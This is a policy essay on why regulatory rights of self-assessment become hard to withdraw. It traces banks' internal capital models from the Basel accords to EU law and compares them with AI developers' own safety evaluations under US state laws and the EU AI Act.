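# Why rights of self-assessment become hard to withdraw: banks' internal models and AI developers' safety evaluations

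## How banks came to calculate their own capital requirements

A self-assessment right legally entitles a firm to have its own measurement of its risk count towards meeting a regulatory requirement. Large banks have held one since the late 1990s. With a supervisor's permission, they use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. Regulators later came to distrust many of the results but have found the permission hard to withdraw. A similar but much newer arrangement is taking shape for companies that develop advanced AI systems. They test their own models for dangerous capabilities, and those tests are acquiring legal standing.

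### Capital, risk weights and the capital ratio

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' equity. A bank with €100 of loans, €92 of debt and €8 of capital can lose €8 before it owes more than it owns. Some borrowers default every year, and banks cover those losses with the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside. Capital is for bad years, when losses are far above average.

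Banks would rather hold less capital than regulators want. Equity costs them more than debt, largely because debt has tax advantages and implicit government guarantees, as Lall explains in *From failure to failure* (2012), a study of the politics behind the international rules. Banks therefore regard a capital requirement as a kind of tax, and for the largest banks, even a tiny percentage cut in the requirement can be worth billions of dollars.

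The international rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. Its members, today central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, agree on minimum standards that each then has to bring into force at home. According to the Committee's published history, the first accord, in 1988, arose from concern that capital ratios at the main international banks were falling while risks grew. The 1988 Accord required capital of at least 8% of a bank's risk-weighted assets (RWA), which the bank calculated by multiplying each exposure by a risk weight. A loan to a company had a weight of 100%, so €100 of such lending added €100 to RWA and required €8 of capital. Government bonds could have a weight of zero and require no capital.

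Without risk weights, a safe asset and a risky one would need the same capital, and banks would have a reason to prefer the risky one. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, gives this as the reason for weighting assets by risk, and adds that the weights may be wrong.

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets (RWA). A bank with €8 of capital and €100 of RWA has a ratio of 8%. If its RWA fall to €80, the ratio rises to 10%, although the bank has raised no new capital. Lower risk weights can reduce RWA even if the bank holds exactly the same loans, so it matters a good deal who sets them.

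Banks can calculate their capital requirements in two ways. Under the standardised approach, the rulebook assigns a weight to each broad type of exposure. Under an internal-model approach, the weight depends on the bank's own estimates, once a supervisor has approved the model. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, point out that anyone can compare standardised figures across banks, but that a uniform weight can mislead when two banks do very different business under the same label.

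### The first permission: trading losses

Banks first won the right to use their own models for market risk, the risk of losing money when prices move. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standardised charge. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington-based lobby for major US and European banks, objected that the proposal took no account of the more sophisticated techniques banks already had. Two years later the Committee revised the proposal to allow banks' own models. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) says the main feature of the new version was "to respond to the industry's request" for in-house models. The amendment took effect at the end of 1997.

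The models estimate value-at-risk, the amount that losses on a bank's trading positions should exceed only 1% of the time over ten trading days. The bank calculates it each day using at least a year of past data. Its capital charge is the higher of the previous day's value-at-risk and three times the average over the last sixty business days. A bank with an average value-at-risk of €10 million would normally hold at least €30 million in capital.

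Some banks told the Committee that their models were precise enough not to need a multiplier, and there were complaints that a factor of three would remove the incentive to use models. The Committee kept the multiplier, answering that extreme price movements occur more often than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that the past is a poor guide when volatility changes abruptly, and that no model adequately captures exceptional events. It also told supervisors to compare each model's predictions with what then happened, and to raise the multiplier if the model had predicted badly.

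The Committee had reason to be cautious. Lall reports that in the Committee's own trial, different banks' models had produced widely different charges for the same trading book. Bankers Trust, an American bank, later reported that during the Russian crisis of 1998 it had lost more than its one-day 99% value-at-risk on five days in a single quarter. A quarter has a little over sixty trading days, so with a sound model this should happen less than once a quarter on average.

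### The bargain over lending

Most banks carry most of their risk in lending, and the Committee had its own reasons to want something better than the 1988 weights for it. The weights required the same capital for a loan to a blue-chip company as for a retail customer's overdraft. Banks could shift towards riskier, higher-yielding loans within a category, or move assets off their balance sheets, without the capital ratio reflecting either change.

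In January 2001 the Basel Committee set out its alternative, the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which a bank's own assessments of its borrowers help determine its capital requirement. *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001) gives two aims. Requirements would track the drivers of credit losses more closely, and banks would have an incentive to keep improving their risk management. In exchange, a bank had to meet minimum standards on data, validation and oversight of its rating system, and get explicit approval from its supervisor.

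The final accord, Basel II, followed in June 2004. It extended the same idea to operational risk, meaning losses from causes such as fraud, failed systems and human error. A bank could hold capital equal to a fixed percentage of its gross income, or it could build its own measure of the risk under the "advanced measurement approach". For banks on the advanced approaches, the Basel Committee set a temporary floor at 90% of the old requirement from the end of 2007 and 80% from the end of 2008.

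### What the bank estimates

The IRB approach uses three inputs. Suppose a company has drawn €600,000 of a €1 million credit line.

The probability of default is the share of borrowers in the company's rating grade that the bank expects to default within a year; say 1%. Exposure at default is the amount the company will owe if it does default. Firms in trouble tend to draw on whatever credit they have left, so the bank might put this at €800,000. Loss given default is the part of that sum the bank will not get back after selling collateral and pursuing the debt; say 40%. Multiplied together, the three give the expected loss:

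1% × €800,000 × 40% = €3,200 a year.

The bank is supposed to cover that €3,200 out of pricing and provisions, and to hold capital for losses beyond it. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005) explains that banks supply the three inputs and the Committee specifies the formula that turns them into a capital requirement. The requirement is set so that losses should exceed a bank's resources in only about one year in a thousand.

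This division of labour still leaves the bank a great deal of influence over its capital requirement. In the formula, required capital rises in proportion to loss given default, so a bank that estimates 20% needs half as much capital for the same loan as one that estimates 40%. For that reason the rules distinguish two versions. Under the foundation approach, a bank lending to companies or other banks estimates only the probability of default, and supervisors set the other two inputs. Under the advanced approach, it estimates all three. For retail lending, such as mortgages and credit cards, every IRB bank estimates all three.

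### What the large banks asked for, and what they got

According to GlobalCapital's *The Basel Proposals*, a financial press account from the time of the negotiations, the most sophisticated banks ultimately wanted regulators to go further and accept complete credit-risk models, as they already did for market risk. Such a model measures the risk of the whole portfolio and counts diversification as reducing it. For example, a loan to a shipping firm adds less risk to a bank that otherwise lends to farmers than to one that lends to shipyards.

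The Basel Committee refused to let banks use such models to set capital. Its *Summary of Responses Received* restates its conclusion of April 1999 that the models might well help banks and supervisors, but that regulators would need to be confident in them before allowing that use. Under the formula the Committee eventually adopted, the capital required for a loan depends only on that loan and not on what else the bank holds, because the Committee judged that accounting for the rest of the portfolio would be too complex for most banks and supervisors. The IIF was still complaining in mid-2004. *Basel harmony still a long way off, notes IIF*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, listed the treatment of diversification among the lobby's unresolved issues, along with the regulators' power to scale up every bank's requirement if total capital fell too far.

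The large banks did, though, win recognition of their own risk measurement, which was the central point and which the IIF had been pressing for since November 1997. Regulators were sceptical at first. Economists at the Bank of England saw "significant hurdles", and two at the Federal Reserve found the rating systems of large American banks less advanced than people had assumed. The first consultation paper, in 1999, included only a few paragraphs on the idea. By mid-2000, Lall writes, every member of the Committee had accepted it. Most small banks noticed only when the second draft appeared in 2001, and an officer of an American community bankers' association later told Lall that by then the modelling approach "was already set in stone".

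The Committee had promised that the new accord would at least maintain the overall level of capital. Yet a US impact study forecast that minimum requirements for advanced IRB banks would fall by 15.5% on average. An international study in 2006 forecast a fall of up to 26.7% for these banks and a rise of 1.7% for banks on the standardised approach. Both forecasts were made before the temporary floors had any effect, but they show how much banks stood to gain from permission to use their own models.

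Lall calls the result regulatory capture. Young (2012) disagrees in *Transnational regulatory capture*, which draws on archives and interviews about the same negotiations. Young found that lobbyists had unprecedented access but not always influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. Young's earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), had shown that the success of lobbying campaigns varied greatly depending on whether businesses were in conflict with one another. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Given the sequence of events, it is hard to believe that the IRB approach would have taken the form it did without the IIF, but the Committee also refused to allow full portfolio models, so it did not give the banks everything they wanted.

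### Doubts after 2008

The financial crisis of 2007–09 damaged the credibility of this system, although credit-risk models under Basel II can hardly have caused losses on loans that banks had made before the rules applied. Under the accord's timetable, banks could use the foundation version of the IRB approach only from the end of 2006. Banks began using the advanced version in their 2008 financial year, according to the IIF's *Basel's Evolution* (2016), and US regulators first allowed banks to use the American rules, the advanced approaches, in February 2014. But at the height of the crisis, according to the Basel Committee, a wide range of stakeholders lost faith in banks' risk-weighted capital ratios. The Committee then set out to learn how far those ratios depended on which bank calculated them.

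The Basel Committee published a study of market risk in January 2013 and one of lending that July. The second study used supervisory data from more than 100 major banks. The committee also gave 32 large international banking groups from 13 jurisdictions the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and companies, and asked them to assess its risk with their own models. Because the borrowers were identical, any differences in the results had to come from the practices of banks and their supervisors.

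The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but they disagreed on the level of risk, in both the probability of default and the loss given default. Against a benchmark capital ratio of 10%, 22 of the 32 banks were within one percentage point. The outliers deviated by as much as two points in either direction, so two banks with the same loans and the same capital could have reported ratios of 8% and 12%.

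The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), the announcement that accompanied the study, attributes most of the variation in actual banks' risk weights to differences in what they hold. A bank full of well-secured mortgages ought to have lower weights than one full of unsecured business loans, and a system that hid this difference would have failed at its purpose. The remaining variation was unjustified, and it was smaller but still material. Not all of it came from banks understating their risks. Supervisors' practices also differed, and large companies, banks and governments default so rarely that there is little data for estimating their risk. A low estimate might reflect thin evidence, an honest difference in method or a wish to hold less capital, and the exercise provided no way to distinguish between these.

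A second study of lending, in 2016, used data from 35 banks on loans to households and small firms. Average risk weights on residential mortgages ranged from 5% at one bank to 80% at another. At the basic 8% requirement, the first bank would need €0.40 of capital for every €100 of mortgages and the second would need €6.40. This range is weaker evidence than the 2013 exercise because it came from real portfolios. House prices, repossession law and the size of borrowers' deposits vary between countries, and the Committee accepted that local circumstances explained part of the spread.

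Its comparison of estimates with outcomes was more troubling. Averaged across banks, predicted default rates matched actual ones reasonably well. Estimates of loss given default were less accurate, and the gaps were much wider at individual banks. Differences between national housing markets cannot excuse two problems described in the Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016): some estimates had no empirical support, and some banks had used data on one class of asset to support estimates for an unrelated one.

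In March 2016 the Committee proposed to ban the IRB approach for lending to banks and the largest companies, and for holdings of shares, as Central Banking reported in *Basel Committee restricts bank options for internal modelling*. The IIF conceded that year that all models are imperfect, but maintained that banks' own models were still "the best available option" for estimating their true risks.

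The reform the Committee agreed in December 2017 was milder than its proposal. It removed the IRB approach for shares. For lending to banks and to companies with annual revenue above €500 million, it removed only the advanced version, so a lender may still estimate how likely these borrowers are to default. It also ended internal models for operational risk and introduced an output floor, which stops a bank's total RWA from falling below 72.5% of the standardised figure. Banks kept the right to use their own estimates for most other lending. As of August 2026, the Basel Framework still lets banks choose between two broad methods for credit risk, one of which uses their own estimates.

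## What it means for a self-assessment right to be entrenched

Banks have kept the right to model most of their lending despite regulators' doubts, but that alone does not show the right is entrenched. Regulators might have left it in place because it works well, or because they lacked the power to end it.

A self-assessment right is entrenched when the regulator may lawfully withdraw it and has a reason to do so, but leaves it in place because withdrawing it has become harder since it was granted.

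### Benefit against a rising cost

Let B(t) be the benefit of withdrawing the right at time t, for example the bank failures that higher capital would prevent. Let C(t) be the cost of withdrawing it at that time, and C(0) the cost just after the grant. If the regulator has the legal power to act and does not, the right is entrenched when

C(0) < B(t) < C(t).

The left half expresses the reason to withdraw the right, which is that the benefit is large enough to have justified withdrawal at the original cost. The right half expresses the obstacle, which is that the cost has since risen above the benefit. For example, a right is entrenched if withdrawing it would bring a benefit worth €5 billion, and would have cost €2 billion at the start but costs €8 billion now. If the benefit were only €1 billion, withdrawal would never have been worthwhile. If the cost had been €8 billion from the start,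 the obstacle would be ordinary inertia. If the benefit were €10 billion and the regulator still did nothing, cost could not be the explanation.

Nobody can measure these quantities that precisely, but the inequality shows that a claim of entrenchment needs evidence that the cost rose, not merely that it is high.

C covers only costs that weigh on the regulator. A bank's own losses matter when they reach the regulator in some form, such as reduced lending, lobbying or a court case. The cost has five main components:

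- The capital cliff, which is the sudden rise in required capital when a bank loses its permission. It becomes harder to absorb once the bank has expanded its lending or paid dividends on the strength of the lower requirement.
- Past investment in models, data and staff, much of which would lose its value.
- The regulator's dependence on firms' expertise, which it would have to replace before it could set a sound alternative.
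- Resistance from a government that wants to protect a national champion.
- The legal work of justifying the decision.

The least obvious component is legal. Banks in the euro area can ask a review board to re-examine decisions by the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest of them. The ECB's *Administrative Board of Review*, an account of the board's first ten years, states that more intrusive measures need fuller reasoning. Revoking permission to use a model intrudes more on a bank that has built its business around it, so under the same principle the burden of justification can grow along with the other obstacles to withdrawal.

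The four proposed mechanisms of entrenchment are the capital cliff, past investment, dependence on expertise and protection of national firms. All are inferred from particular cases. To isolate the effect of one, such as the capital cliff, a researcher would have to compare regulators who faced a large cliff with otherwise similar regulators who faced a small one.

There is better evidence that policies in general persist. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), studied more than 800 state policies put to close referendums in the United States since 1900. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later. Because policies that barely passed should be about as good, on average, as policies that barely failed, merit cannot explain all of this persistence. However, the result does not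 show whether policies become harder to withdraw over time or were always hard to withdraw, and a referendum is very different from a supervisor's permission.

### The case that models last on merit

The best defence of internal models is that they use what a bank knows about its borrowers. Suppose a bank lends to two manufacturers, one sound and one shaky, neither with a credit rating. The standardised approach would normally give both the same risk weight, because it relies on agencies' ratings to distinguish between companies. Most companies in the EU do not seek a rating, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1623* (2024), which brought the 2017 Basel reform into EU law. The bank has seen both manufacturers' accounts and payments for years and can tell them apart. If the rules make no use of that knowledge, the bank has the same reason to prefer the riskier borrower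 as it had under the 1988 weights.

Loans for assets such as ships and aircraft raise a similar problem. European lenders usually secure them with pledges that give the lender substantial control over the income the asset produces. EU legislators judged the new standardised weights too crude to reflect this protection. They feared that banks would stop financing some projects or choose riskier ones with the same weight, so they gave high-quality loans of this kind a lower weight until the end of 2032.

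Ending a permission therefore means replacing one imperfect measure with another. The Basel Committee had found that the older standardised approach set requirements too high for some loans and too low for others, so it revised that approach in the same reform.

The second part of the defence is that the prospect of a lower capital requirement gives a bank a reason to meet the standards attached to a permission. EU legislators accepted this argument when they set minimum values for banks' own estimates. They reasoned that if the minimums were too high, banks might give up the IRB approach and the risk-management standards that come with it. But the same saving in capital also rewards a bank for underestimating its risks.

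The Basel Committee's 2013 findings partly support the defence, since most of the variation in risk weights reflected what banks held. But the European Union's regulation cites the Committee's finding that internal models tend to underestimate risk, especially for certain types of exposure, and adds that some banks modelled portfolios for which they had too little data. Merit is therefore a more convincing explanation for credit cards and mortgages, where defaults are frequent enough to study, than for loans to large companies and other banks. The 2017 reform made roughly the same distinction. However, the Committee had also found unsupported estimates of loss given default in household lending.

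A practical test of whether a right survives on merit or through entrenchment is whether the regulator would grant the same permission today to a bank that had never held it. Such a bank doesn't depend on the model, so the cost of refusing it permission is close to C(0). If the regulator would grant the permission, the right probably survives on merit. If the regulator would refuse but lets an otherwise identical bank keep an old permission, entrenchment is the more likely explanation.

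### Capture, path dependence and policy feedback

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry's interests instead of the public's. A captured regulator would keep a self-assessment right even if it were easy to withdraw, and may have been captured before it granted the right. Lall's account of Basel II is about capture when the right was granted, so it does not explain why regulators kept internal models after they had come to doubt them.

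Entrenchment and capture can still reinforce each other. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, a review of research on how policies reshape politics, notes that government intervention often comes to depend on information and skilled staff that the affected groups control, which gives those groups more power to turn their preferences into policy. A regulator that began with a purely practical need for banks' expertise could end up deferring to them. A change of leadership would help to distinguish entrenchment from capture. New officials with no ties to the industry would end a right that survived only through capture, but if the right were entrenched, they would face the same difficulties in withdrawing it as their predecessors.

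Path dependence is closer to entrenchment. Political scientists use the term loosely to mean that earlier events affect later ones. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a narrower meaning, in which each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely because switching to an alternative keeps getting harder. Pierson illustrates this with an urn that holds one black ball and one red. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first few draws largely determine the final mix.

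Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four features that produce this pattern in technology, and argues that political institutions often share them. It is easy to see how each might apply to internal models:

- Large set-up costs reward sticking with one option. A bank that has built a database of defaults can use it for many years.
- Learning makes continued use more productive, as staff become better at running the models.
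- Coordination makes an option more valuable as others adopt it. Banks and supervisors in many countries can share methods and terms.
- Expectations can fulfil themselves. Banks that expect the approach to last will invest in it, which makes it more likely to last.

These features explain why a bank would want to keep its models, but they affect a regulator only indirectly, through the costs listed earlier. Entrenchment, unlike path dependence, also requires an authority with both the power and a reason to change course. Nobody has the authority to recall the QWERTY keyboard, a standard example in the path dependence literature. A path-dependent process may also settle on a good outcome, whereas a right counts as entrenched only if the regulator has a reason to end it.

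Some economists doubt that costly lock-in is common. Pierson discusses Liebowitz and Margolis's objection that markets will usually correct such mistakes, because investors can profit by moving to a better option. Pierson replies that this correction is much weaker in politics, where competition and learning work poorly, officials have short time horizons, and institutions are designed to make change difficult. The point about time horizons fits bank capital well, because an official who withdraws a permission will hear the complaints at once, while the benefit may arrive only in the next crisis, when someone else holds the post.

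Policy feedback is the broadest of these ideas. It covers any way in which a policy changes later politics, including by provoking opposition to itself. Entrenchment is one possible result, and Pierson's 1993 article gives an example. In US Social Security, today's workers pay for today's pensioners. Moving to private savings would make one generation pay twice, once for its parents' retirement and once for its own, and this made major privatisation unthinkable under President Reagan. Britain's earnings-related scheme had not yet matured, so the double payment was much smaller, and Margaret Thatcher's government was able to shift a good deal of provision to the private sector.

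Pierson concludes from such cases that to identify the effects of lock-in, a researcher needs a comparable case in which it did not occur. Lock-in is also easy to miss because once an alternative looks hopeless, people stop arguing for it. If no regulator is proposing to withdraw a right, that may be because the right works well or because everyone has given up on withdrawing it.

### What EU law lets supervisors do

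EU law satisfies the first condition, the power to withdraw. Article 101 of *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013), the main EU law on bank supervision, requires supervisors to review at least every three years whether banks meet the conditions for using internal models. For market risk, the original directive also required supervisors to act if a bank's losses exceeded its model's predictions so often that the model was evidently inaccurate. They had to revoke permission to use the model or impose measures to get it improved promptly.

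The EU has since changed that rule. Supervisors must now review the conditions of the permission or impose measures, and the paragraph no longer contains the word "revoke". According to the legal database Eurlexa, the amending directive has applied since 11 January 2026. The change may be due more to redrafting than to leniency, since the new wording refers to individual trading desks and an additional accuracy test, both part of new trading-book rules that the EU has postponed to January 2027.

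A more general paragraph of Article 101, covering every kind of internal model, still provides for revocation. A bank that no longer meets the requirements must either show that the effect of its non-compliance is immaterial or present a plan and a deadline for meeting them again. If the plan looks unlikely to work, the supervisor must demand a better one. If the bank probably cannot comply in time and has not shown that the effect is immaterial, the supervisor must revoke the permission or limit it to the areas where the bank complies or soon can.

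Supervisors also have milder measures, which apply while the bank keeps its model. From the lightest to the most restrictive, they are roughly as follows:

1. A higher multiplier. If a bank has an average value-at-risk of €10 million, raising the factor from 3 to 3.5 raises its normal charge from €30 million to €35 million.
2. A capital add-on. The bank calculates its requirement as before and then holds an extra amount, which the supervisor sets.
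3. A limit on use. The bank may use the model for some portfolios and must use the standardised approach for the others.

The directive does not require supervisors to try these in order, although the review board's insistence on proportionate measures favours the milder ones. In a decision of August 2021, the ECB (2021) treats all three as forms of "limitation", which covers any condition that restricts or modifies the permitted use of a model.

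A different rule governs reversion, a bank's move back to a simpler method. Article 149 of the EU's capital requirements regulation lets a bank leave the IRB approach only with prior permission. The bank must show that it is not leaving to lower its capital requirement, that the nature and complexity of its exposures make the move necessary, and that leaving would not materially harm its solvency or ability to manage risk. Article 313 set the same conditions for operational-risk models, which the EU has since abolished.

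These conditions stop a bank from using models only where they give the lower capital requirement. Awkwardly, they also bar a bank from leaving if the resulting rise in its capital requirement would threaten its solvency. Article 149 binds only banks, so it does not prevent supervisors from revoking permission to use models. It may still contribute to entrenchment indirectly, by keeping banks in the IRB approach while their investment and their supervisors' dependence grow.

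The 2024 revision left Article 149 in place, and the legal publisher Better Regulation lists it as applicable and unamended. But the revision added a temporary exception. From 9 July 2024 to 10 July 2027, a bank that already had IRB permission may make one request to revert, for one or more classes of exposure. It must give six months' notice, and the supervisor has three months to object. The supervisor may refuse a request that aims to exploit differences between the rules, but a fall in required capital does not by itself justify refusal. The separate solvency condition does not apply.

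In its annual report on supervision in 2025, the ECB writes that it received numerous applications from banks to revert to simpler approaches, especially for small portfolios and those with little data, as standards for models became stricter. Some banks have also given up market-risk models. So a right of self-assessment does not always become harder to give up, and one that was once entrenched could stop being so.

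No count of revoked permissions was found, but the ECB's figures on its investigations provide indirect evidence. The ECB launched 77 investigations of internal models in 2025. More than 90% followed banks' requests to approve a new model, a change or an extension, and the ECB itself initiated only about 5%. The investigations produced an average of 16 findings each, almost half of them of high severity. Serious faults are evidently common, but many are in documentation or IT systems. A bank can repair these, so they give a supervisor little reason to end the permission. A low number of revocations would also be hard to interpret, because a bank that expects to lose its permission may apply to revert first.

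The ECB is also making permissions easier to maintain. It announced that from 1 October 2026 banks could start using material changes to credit-risk models shortly after submitting a complete application, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB streamlines how it supervises banks' internal models* (2026). This spares banks from running old and new versions in parallel.

### A permission loaded with add-ons

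Suppose a bank would need €100 million of capital for a portfolio under the standardised approach and €60 million under its own model. The supervisor finds faults in the model and imposes a €15 million add-on. The bank keeps its permission to use the model, but now saves €25 million of capital instead of €40 million.

Whether the right is entrenched depends on why the supervisor stopped there. If €15 million covers the risk that the model misses, the supervisor has little reason left to revoke the permission, and the second condition fails. But the supervisor may believe that only the full €100 million would be safe, and fear that the bank could not raise the remaining €25 million without cutting its lending. If the bank's reliance on the lower requirement created that difficulty, the right is entrenched, although it is worth less than before.

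An outsider cannot tell the two situations apart on the day of the decision. It may become possible later, because the directive requires a non-compliant bank to have a plan and a deadline. If the add-on ends once the bank has repaired its model, that suggests the measure worked. If the supervisor keeps renewing the add-on long after the deadline while the faults remain, it has probably found revocation too difficult.

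### A permission under a floor

The output floor limits the value of a permission but leaves the permission in place. The EU is phasing the floor in, starting at 55% of the standardised figure in 2026 and rising yearly to 70% in 2029 and 72.5% after that. For a bank with RWA of €100 billion under the standardised approaches and €60 billion under its models, the floor has no effect at 55% but raises RWA to €72.5 billion at 72.5%.

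The bank still gains from its models, because without them it would have RWA of €100 billion. But it gains nothing from a lower estimate, because its total is €72.5 billion whether its models produce €60 billion or €50 billion. The permission now gives it a fixed reduction of 27.5%.

The effect is more striking for a single model. Suppose the supervisor withdraws permission for one portfolio, and that portfolio's RWA rise from €10 billion to €20 billion. The bank's modelled total rises from €60 billion to €70 billion, which is still below the floor, so its capital requirement does not change. For a bank in this position, the floor can therefore make individual permissions less entrenched, even though withdrawing all of them at once would still raise its RWA by €27.5 billion.

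In the EU, the floor itself depends partly on banks' own estimates. Until the end of 2032, a bank calculating the floor may give an unrated company a weight of 65%, instead of the usual 100%, if the bank estimates the company's probability of default at no more than 0.5%.

Only a floor of 100% would stop the permissions, taken together, from reducing the bank's required capital. The bank would still hold the permissions but would no longer have a self-assessment right, because its own measurements could not help it meet the requirement. There would then be no right to entrench unless legislators later lowered the floor, in which case the old permissions could reduce required capital again without a supervisor having to grant them again.

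## What legal standing AI developers' own safety assessments have

A bank's right to assess itself comes as a permission for a particular model, so there is seldom any doubt about whether the bank has it. The position of AI developers is less clear. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest developers to assess the dangers of their own systems, but this requirement does not by itself give developers a right to have their results carry legal weight.

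### Dangerous-capability evaluations and safety frameworks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a weapon. To find out whether a new model could help an untrained person make a pathogen, a developer might give the model a long set of questions about laboratory work, or ask volunteers to plan a harmless procedure of similar difficulty, half of them with the model's help and half without. The resulting score does not by itself oblige anyone to act.

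A safety framework is a document in which the developer states which risks it tests for, what scores will lead it to act, and what it will then do. The developer chooses the test, the threshold and the response. For instance, it might promise that if the volunteers with the model do twice as well as the others, it will release the model only with filters against questions about pathogens.

Developers wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that major developers had already made these frameworks an industry practice, but found that not all developers reported enough to protect the public.

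A bank's internal model corresponds to an AI developer's framework and the tests it prescribes, because both are used to measure risk. Despite the shared word, it does not correspond to the AI model, which is the source of the risk.

### Duty, substitution and benefit

A law can treat a developer's self-assessment in three ways:

- It can impose a duty, by ordering the developer to assess itself and perhaps to publish the results.
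- It can allow substitution, by letting the developer assess itself in place of a test by someone else.
- It can attach a benefit, for example by presuming that a developer that has assessed itself complies with other rules, or by limiting its liability if something goes wrong.

A duty alone is a burden, so a firm usually has little reason to fight its repeal. Substitution and benefit are self-assessment rights in the sense used for banks. In both, the firm's own measurement helps it meet a requirement or avoid a cost, so a firm that loses either one is worse off.

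The EU's AI Act lets self-assessment replace outside certification, though for a different kind of product. Article 43, as enacted in 2024, lets the maker of certain biometric systems choose between the two if it has fully applied the official technical standards. If no such standards exist, it must go to an outside certifier.

### State laws in the United States

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.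 In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control.

When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

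These are duties, but because SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, the developer's test results have some legal force. If the tests put a model below a threshold in the framework, SB 53 does not require the safeguards that the framework reserves for models above that threshold. This is at most a weak right of self-assessment, because the developer also wrote the framework's requirements and can rewrite them.

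No California official approves the framework or the assessment. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if a developer fails to publish a framework, breaks it, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The ban on such statements does not cover those that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The developer must review its own framework at least once a year. From 2027, the state's technology department must advise each year on whether to update the law's main definitions.

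New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Kwon and Casper (2026) compare American and European rules in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* and find the act's provisions on internal use nearly identical to California's. One difference is that New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks, and to renew it every two years. The office therefore knows which companies to watch. But Kwon and Casper point out that officials in both states receive summaries instead of the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them.

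Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

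*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audit as a check that companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could therefore certify that a developer had followed a weak framework.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, also lets a developer comply by following a designated federal rule instead. The federal rule must be substantially equivalent and require independent audits, and a developer that breaks it also breaks the Illinois law. This spares companies duplicate regulation but gives no extra weight to a developer's own measurement. The same text requires a yearly official report from 2029, with any recommended changes to the law.

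A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would offer developers a much larger benefit, protection from liability for "critical harms". A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report when it released the model. Critical harms are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention.

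Suppose a model helps someone make a chemical weapon that kills 200 people. Under the bill, the victims' families could not hold the developer liable if it had been careless but not reckless and had followed its own protocol. The protocol would have to summarise the developer's tests, thresholds and safeguards, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could skip both documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated. The bill would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

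A liability shield of this kind would be a full self-assessment right, and developers would have as much reason to defend it as banks have to defend their lower capital requirements.

### The European Union

Among the laws in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to granting developers of the most capable models a self-assessment right. Since 2 August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do so. Its Safety and Security chapter lets each signatory define its own risk tiers and criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

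The benefit comes from Article 55 of the Act, which lets a developer rely on the code to demonstrate that it complies until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. A developer that follows neither the code nor a standard must show the European Commission that its own methods are adequate. A signatory's self-assessment therefore counts towards a legal requirement, but only because the signatory accepted a common procedure. Kwon and Casper stress that the discretion has limits. A developer can decide how to grade its model's risks but not whether the Act applies.

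The Commission has stronger powers to reject an assessment than any of the three American states. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act's original timetable, its power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, began on 2 August 2026. The right to rely on the code would end once a harmonised standard replaced it, but the Act gives no date for one.

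### Federal measures and pre-emption

Federal policy has so far been voluntary. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 created a framework under which developers can work with federal agencies on national-security assessments, and that the order ruled out mandatory licensing before release. There is therefore no compulsory federal test that a developer could replace with its own.

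Two bills would change this. One, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy code, training data and model weights on request, and would bar them from releasing a model unless they comply. A developer's own assessment would not satisfy that requirement.

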